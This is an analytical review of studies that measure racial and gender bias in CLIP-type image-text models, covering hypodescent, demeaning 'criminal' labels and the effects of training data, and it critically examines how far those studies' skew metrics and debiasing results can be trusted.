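In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) looked for hypodescent in CLIP. Hypodescent is the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status, and Americans know a strict form of it as the "one-drop rule". To avoid relying on FairFace's guessed race labels, the researchers used the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised portraits of 597 volunteers in the United States who stated their own race.

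They used an image generator to morph a portrait of a Black, Asian or Latino person into one of a White person of the same gender, in steps of 5%. Each series had 21 images, and they made 1,000 series for each of six pairings. For every image, they checked whether CLIP rated it more similar to "a photo of a White person" or to the same text with the other group's name. The table shows how often CLIP rated the image closer to the other group's label, by the non-White portrait's share of the mixture.

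| Series | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina–White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black–White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black–White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian–White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino–White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

Hypodescent should push the midpoint figure above 50%. The figure was far above 50% for all three series of women, but below it for Asian–White and Latino–White men. The 53.8% for Black–White men is borderline. Even with 1,000 independent series, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, and these series were not independent, because the same volunteers' faces recur. In similar experiments on people, psychologists found a stronger effect for men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that CLIP is more sensitive to racial features in women because captions focus on women's looks, but they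 did not test this.

The 50% mark is also a midpoint only in the image generator's internal code, so a face at that point may still look more like one of the two portraits it blends. The study does not report how people label the same images, so it can't show how much of the 89.1% for Asian–White women is bias in CLIP.

The similarity scores also suggest that the "White" label is weak. As the faces changed from Black to White, their average similarity to "a photo of a White person" hardly changed and stayed close to their similarity to "a photo of a person". Nearly all the change was in their similarity to the "Black" label. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that White is the default race in CLIP. A model that had learned little from the word "White" would behave the same way, and a different word, such as "Caucasian", might shift the point at which CLIP switches labels. But a weak label can't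 fully explain the results, because CLIP matched more than half of the Asian–White men at the midpoint more closely to "White" than to "Asian".

Forcing CLIP to choose between two labels also affects the result. When the team added "mixed race" to the list, CLIP on average scored it highest for the images in the middle of the Black–White male series. But similarity to "mixed race" was higher towards the Black end, rather than peaking in the middle as it should have if CLIP were detecting a blend.

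Wolfe and colleagues had started from OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which reported that CLIP gave the correct race label to 58.3% of the White faces in FairFace and 91.3% of the faces from the other six groups. CLIP therefore gave about four in ten White faces another race label, but labelled at most 8.7% of the other faces White. Hypodescent would produce this imbalance if many of the mislabelled people had mixed ancestry, but FairFace doesn't record ancestry. The same imbalance would arise, whatever their ancestry, if CLIP matched the label "White" only weakly to faces.

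The team also measured whether the morphed faces were closer to 25 unpleasant words, such as "murder" and "poison", or to 25 pleasant ones, such as "love" and "peace". They first checked this measure against people's pleasantness ratings of 900 pictures and found a correlation of 0.77. In the Black–White series, the more strongly a face matched the "Black" label, the closer it was to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. All the original portraits had neutral expressions, so smiles are unlikely to explain this. The relationship was reversed for the "Asian" label. But *MultiModal Bias* (2023), which used other images and phrases, found that CLIP's associations were more negative for Chinese people than for Americans, so the favourable result for Asian faces may not generalise.

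### Who counts as American

The Chicago Face Database is a convenient test of whom a model associates with being American, because everyone in it took part in the United States. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, compared its portraits with eight in-group words, such as "we" and "ours", and eight out-group words, such as "they" and "others". In CLIP, White faces were more associated with the in-group words than Asian faces were, by 0.46 standard deviations, and more than Latino faces, by 0.45. CLIP showed no difference between White and Black faces, although the paper's abstract reports that White people are more associated with the in-group words than Black people are. Only the other two models in the study showed that difference.

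The paper's most striking figures also come from one of those other models, BLIP, which can answer questions about pictures. When the researchers asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latinos and 3% of Asians. Its captions never mentioned the race of a White person, but they mentioned that of Asian people up to 36% of the time. This resembles CLIP's markedness, but in text that a user would read. BLIP's connection to CLIP is indirect, in that most of BLIP's training pairs came from LAION-400M, which LAION had filtered with CLIP. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) wrongly describes the question-answering system as using CLIP to process images.

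In the image-generation test, Wolfe and Caliskan gave each portrait to an image generator and used CLIP to steer it towards the text "an American person". After 80 rounds of adjustment, the brightness of a small square of the forehead had risen by 35% for Black people. But skin became lighter for people of all races, including White people, so some of the change may come from the generator, which was trained on paintings, rather than from the word "American".

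### Beyond a single version of CLIP

The markedness and morphing studies tested only ViT-B/32, a sensible choice in 2022, when it made up more than 98% of CLIP downloads from Hugging Face's software library. Hausladen and colleagues' repetition also used ViT-B/32, so it doesn't show whether the larger ViT-L/14, which OpenAI used for its denigration figures, treats the same kind of person as the default.

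*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested eight versions of OpenAI's CLIP and one OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. It used photographs of ten White women who had posed with the same expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. In seven of the nine models, texts that mentioned anger were more strongly associated with the shirt photographs. For sadness, this was true of five models. The comparison is well controlled because the same women appear in both outfits, but without photographs of men it can't show that the effect is specific to women.

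For another test, which did include men, the team collected from Google 20 pictures each of female and male chief executives, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. Eight of the nine models associated the women's pictures more strongly than the men's with descriptions of sex rather than descriptions of their profession. Seven models did the same for doctors, and three did for scientists.

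## Repeating the tests on open copies of CLIP

OpenAI trained all its CLIP models on the same unpublished data, so comparing them can't show whether a bias comes from the data or the design. OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains models of CLIP's design on public data, lets auditors change the data and the design separately. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes image encoders of five sizes trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B and a subset of 80 million image-text pairs.

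The copies are close to the original in general ability. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B classified 75.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's. It was better at finding the picture that belongs to a caption, placing it among the first five results 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's. Because the two models had the same architecture and nearly the same training method, Cherti and colleagues suspected that the data caused the difference.

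The public models that auditors compare usually differ in more than one way. Counting repeats, the LAION-2B models in most comparisons trained on 32 to 34 billion image-text pairs, and the LAION-400M models on about 13 billion. Cherti and colleagues found that small models gained no accuracy from the larger dataset until they also trained for longer, so training time matters too. LAION also used a looser CLIP filter for LAION-2B.

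### A larger dataset and the "criminal" label

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested whether models trained on more data apply demeaning labels to people more or less often. They used 597 portraits with neutral expressions from the Chicago Face Database and gave each model eight labels to choose from. Seven were the animal and crime labels from OpenAI's denigration probe, and the eighth, "human being", was the only acceptable answer. They tested 14 models, but several are successive snapshots of one training run, and only three encoder designs had versions trained on both LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The table shows the percentage of portraits that these models labelled "criminal" after training on each dataset.

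| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5 → 79.6 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 12.4 → 77.4 |
| Latino men | 98.1 → 51.0 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 1.9 → 71.2 |
| White men | 89.3 → 33.3 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 8.1 → 61.3 |
| Asian men | 88.9 → 9.6 | 41.8 → 9.6 | 0.0 → 28.9 |
| Black women | 81.5 → 8.2 | 43.8 → 32.7 | 21.2 → 41.4 |
| Latina women | 16.1 → 0.9 | 20.5 → 14.3 | 3.6 → 39.3 |
| White women | 9.4 → 0.6 | 12.8 → 21.1 | 2.2 → 23.3 |
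| Asian women | 10.5 → 0.0 | 7.5 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 7.0 |

According to the abstract, the larger dataset raised the probability of a "criminal" label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger models, and lowered it by 20% and 47% in the smaller ones. These changes are in percentage points, although the abstract writes them as percentages. The rate for Black men rose about sixfold, and the rate for Latino men rose from about 1 man in 52 to 37 in 52. Both decreases come from ViT-B/32 alone, and another chart in the paper shows a decrease of 37 points for Latino men instead of 47.

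The rise in ViT-L/14 also overstates the change, because "criminal" mostly replaced another crime label, "suspicious person." Among Black men, "criminal" gained 63 points in the paper's chart of all eight labels, while "suspicious person" lost 65 and "human being" gained 1. The pattern was the same for Latino and White men. The model trained on less data already assigned these men insulting labels about as often, though the labels were milder.

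The abstract doesn't mention that women fared worse under ViT-L/14 with the larger dataset. The model chose "human being" 56 percentage points less often for White women, 41 points for Latina women and 15 points for Black women, and gave nearly all of those portraits a crime label instead. With the same change in dataset, the two smaller encoders chose "human being" more often for all eight groups.

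The paper contradicts itself on animal labels. One passage says that scores for "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" were close to zero in every model, but also that the models classified the portraits as these animals instead of as human beings. Only the first statement fits the charts. A model that labels 99.5% of Black men "criminal" can label at most 0.5% of them "gorilla", and the larger dataset changed no animal label by more than 2 points for any group. The decrease in animal labels reported in the abstract therefore involves only a few portraits.

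None of these rates can be compared with the ones OpenAI published, because the tests offered different labels. OpenAI's probe included fourteen ordinary labels that named a race and a gender, so most faces had a label that fitted well. Here the only harmless choice was "a photo of a human being", an odd caption for a portrait. The portraits may also have raised the rates, since an unsmiling face against a plain background looks a little like a police photograph. That would help explain why ViT-B/32 labelled about nine in ten White and Asian men "criminal" as well, but not why the rates differed between groups.

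Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different label set, or even a synonym for "human being", could reverse their results. In their defence, they say they used the standard wording and example code throughout. This makes it unlikely that they picked the labels to get a striking result, but it doesn't show that the result would hold with other labels.

They also used ViT-L/14 to classify the portraits by race and gender. OpenAI's model labelled 23 of the 56 Latina women "Asian", compared with 7 for the LAION-400M version and 10 for the LAION-2B version. The paper counts the increase from 7 to 10 as another case of bias growing with the dataset, but the difference is three women. The gap between OpenAI's model and either copy is much larger.

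### Model size, data quantity and data source

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) came closer to repeating OpenAI's probe. It compared two OpenAI models with four from OpenCLIP on about 10,000 FairFace portraits, using the seven degrading labels and fourteen ordinary ones, such as "a photo of a white man". It also tested all six models on PATA, a set of 4,934 photographs of people in settings such as offices and laboratories.

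For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the paper reports a crime-label rate of 13% on FairFace, in line with OpenAI's own result. But the animal-label rate it reports rounds to 0%, while OpenAI found 4.9%. If the model had given one in seven Black faces an animal label, as in OpenAI's test, those faces alone would have brought the overall rate to about 2%. The paper doesn't comment on the difference. Different wording of the ordinary labels may be the cause, but the paper also describes its scoring in two ways that aren't quite consistent.

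To compare groups, Al Sahili and colleagues used skew, the relative gap between two groups in how often they receive a label. They calculate the gap relative to each group's rate and keep the larger result, which is always the one relative to the lower rate. For groups A and B with rates *p*(A) and *p*(B):

skew = |*p*(A) − *p*(B)| / min(*p*(A), *p*(B))

In the paper's example, a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men "criminal". Dividing the gap of 4 percentage points by 8 gives a skew of 0.50, so Black men receive the label 50% more often. Equal rates give a skew of 0. Racial skew is the average over all pairs of racial groups, of which FairFace has 21. The table gives the results for crime labels.

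| Model and training data | Crime labels, FairFace (%) | Gender skew, FairFace | Racial skew, FairFace | Gender skew, PATA | Racial skew, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, WebImageText | 8 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 1.09 | 3.59 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 6 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 5 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| ViT-L/14, WebImageText | 13 | 0.23 | 5.28 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
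| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 3 | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 3 | 2.65 | 4.02 | 1.24 | 4.64 |

The abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with the same amount of LAION data improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. For crime labels, the table mostly shows the reverse. In ViT-L/14 on FairFace, gender skew rose from 0.23 to 2.18 and racial skew fell from 5.28 to 2.76. Across both encoders and both sets of photographs, gender skew rose in three of four comparisons and racial skew fell in three of four. The paper's results section also calls the LAION models more gender-biased, so the abstract is probably wrong on this point.

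The effect of data quantity on the FairFace results resembles what Birhane and colleagues found. More LAION data raised racial skew in the larger encoder, from 2.76 to 4.02, and lowered it in the smaller one, from 1.64 to 1.30. On PATA, racial skew rose in both. With better ordinary labels to choose from, the rate of crime labels hardly changed as the dataset grew. It stayed at 3% in ViT-L/14 on FairFace, although "criminal" alone had risen by as much as 69 points in the test with eight labels.

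The larger encoder had higher racial skew in five of six comparisons, the most regular pattern in the table. The exception was OpenAI's models on PATA.

### Why skew can mislead

Skew is unstable for rare labels because the lower of the two rates is close to zero, so a small change in it changes the skew a lot. Rates of 2% and 1% give a skew of 1, while rates of 2% and 0.5% give a skew of 3, although the gap is only half a percentage point larger. If one group never receives the label, skew is undefined.

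Most of the apparent rise in gender bias with LAION data comes from the lower overall rate of crime labels. Because FairFace is balanced by gender, the table can be used to estimate roughly how often each gender received those labels. A skew of 0.23 with an overall rate of 13% means rates of about 14.3% and 11.7% for the two genders. The LAION model's skew of 2.18 with an overall rate of 3% means about 4.6% and 1.4%. Its skew is more than nine times as high, but the gap is about 3 percentage points in both models, and the LAION model gives both men and women fewer crime labels.

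Another problem with racial skew is that it can be high mainly because one group hardly ever gets the label, and it doesn't show which groups get it most. Applying the same formula to OpenAI's published rates gives an average of about 4.5, not far from the 5.28 in the table. About three quarters of the total across all pairs comes from the six that include East Asian faces, which received crime labels only 1.3% of the time. Without those six pairs, the average drops to 1.5.

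More common labels give steadier figures. Al Sahili and colleagues also had the models choose among twelve adjectives about warmth and honesty, six positive ("friendly") and six negative ("untrustworthy"). OpenAI's two models chose a negative adjective for 55% and 62% of FairFace portraits, while the models trained on LAION-400M did so for 16% and 20%. Random choice would give 50%, so OpenAI's models were only 5 and 12 percentage points above chance, but the difference between the two data sources is still large.

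### How much of the bias the data predicts

Six models are too few to separate the effects of model size, data quantity and data source. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues) covers 131 CLIP-type models, which have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters and were trained on 26 datasets. The study ran 26 association tests on each model. These tests measure whether images or words for one group lie closer to pleasant than to unpleasant ones, compared with those for another group. The study then used regression to estimate how the 3,406 results depended on the dataset, its size, the architecture and the number of parameters.

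Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced personal names with the word "person". Effect sizes were 0.333 higher on average in models trained on LAION data and 0.351 higher in those trained on WebImageText. The highest figure, 0.608, was for models trained on data that a neural network had selected to improve accuracy.

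The averages of 0.333 and 0.351 are close, which is some evidence that LAION is a reasonable substitute for OpenAI's data, but the evidence is weak because each average combines very different tests. Nearly a third of the tests don't involve people and compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. The regression counts a model as more biased if it has learned that flowers are pleasant, so part of the difference from CC12M may reflect better training.

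The regression also can't rule out the pattern that the two smaller audits found, because it estimates a single effect of dataset size for all models. If more data increases bias in large encoders and reduces it in small ones, the two effects would partly cancel out in that estimate.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the effect of data quantity more cleanly in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained SigLIP, a CLIP-type model with a different training objective, on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, and every model saw the same total number of examples, so neither the mix of data nor the length of training changed. The extra data had no effect on the models' associations between gender and occupation, but it narrowed the differences in accuracy between photographs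 from different regions and income levels. The study didn't test crime labels or race, so it doesn't directly contradict the LAION results, but it suggests that something other than quantity may explain them.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, draws the most direct link between data and bias. They used software to find 200 million people in the dataset's images and label their perceived gender and race. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in the images whose captions contained the word. They then measured how much closer CLIP models trained on the same dataset placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

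A straight line through these points explained 71% of the variation in the models' gender bias when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. The models thus tend to associate a word with men if it appears mostly beside pictures of men. The remaining variation could come from indirect links between words, the training process or errors in the automatic labels. The team got no clear result for race, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

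They counted how often each group appeared with 63 crime-related words. Middle Eastern people appeared with these words three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, Black people about one and a half times as often, and White people 22% less often. If WebImageText resembles LAION-400M in this respect, captions about crime can't explain why White faces received so many crime labels in OpenAI's probe, and the weak "White" label is the likelier cause. The race labels are rough, though, because the software agreed only moderately with human annotators, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

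### Attempts to remove the bias

Retraining CLIP on better data is expensive, so researchers have tried to correct models that are already trained. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a method called Bias Prompts, which removes from the text embeddings whatever distinguishes words such as "male" and "female". On FairFace, it cut gender skew for crime labels in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 1.19 to 0.11. But racial skew rose from 1.81 to 2.95, and the share of faces given a crime label rose from 8% to 28%. In ViT-L/14, that share rose from 13% to 30%.

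This is probably because the ordinary labels in this test describe little besides race and gender. Once the method has removed that information, "a photo of a black man" no longer fits a Black man's face especially well, and the model picks "thief" more often. Judged by skew alone, the correction for ViT-B/32 would have looked successful for gender.

SANER, which adds a small trained layer to the text encoder, did better in the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. On FairFace, it lowered gender skew from 2.65 to 1.92 and racial skew from 4.02 to 2.93, while the crime-label rate stayed at about 3%. It improved neither gender skew nor racial skew on PATA.

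Other tests also found that corrections carry over poorly. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) used FairFace to train a joint correction for image and text embeddings. They measured how over-represented one gender was among CLIP's top search results, which is a different quantity from the skew above. For ViT-B/16, the correction reduced this over-representation from 0.218 to 0.080 on FairFace and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points. On FACET, which contains full-length photographs, over-representation fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. Bias Prompts lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.2 points, and it increased age bias on FairFace when the team used it to correct that bias.

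A more recent approach is to look for the parts of the network responsible for bias. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) identified four attention heads, small components of ViT-L/14, that contribute to gender bias across 42 professions. Switching them off reduced the association between gender and CLIP's errors or choices of profession from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, a decrease of 5%. The same method had a weaker and less consistent effect on age bias.

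Filtering the data before training may achieve more. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) filtered the model's training pairs to reduce imbalances and associations involving sensitive attributes. A measure of the model's general preference for one gender fell from 35.5% in the original SigLIP to 7.3% in a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. They also changed the training method, so the filter may not account for the whole drop.
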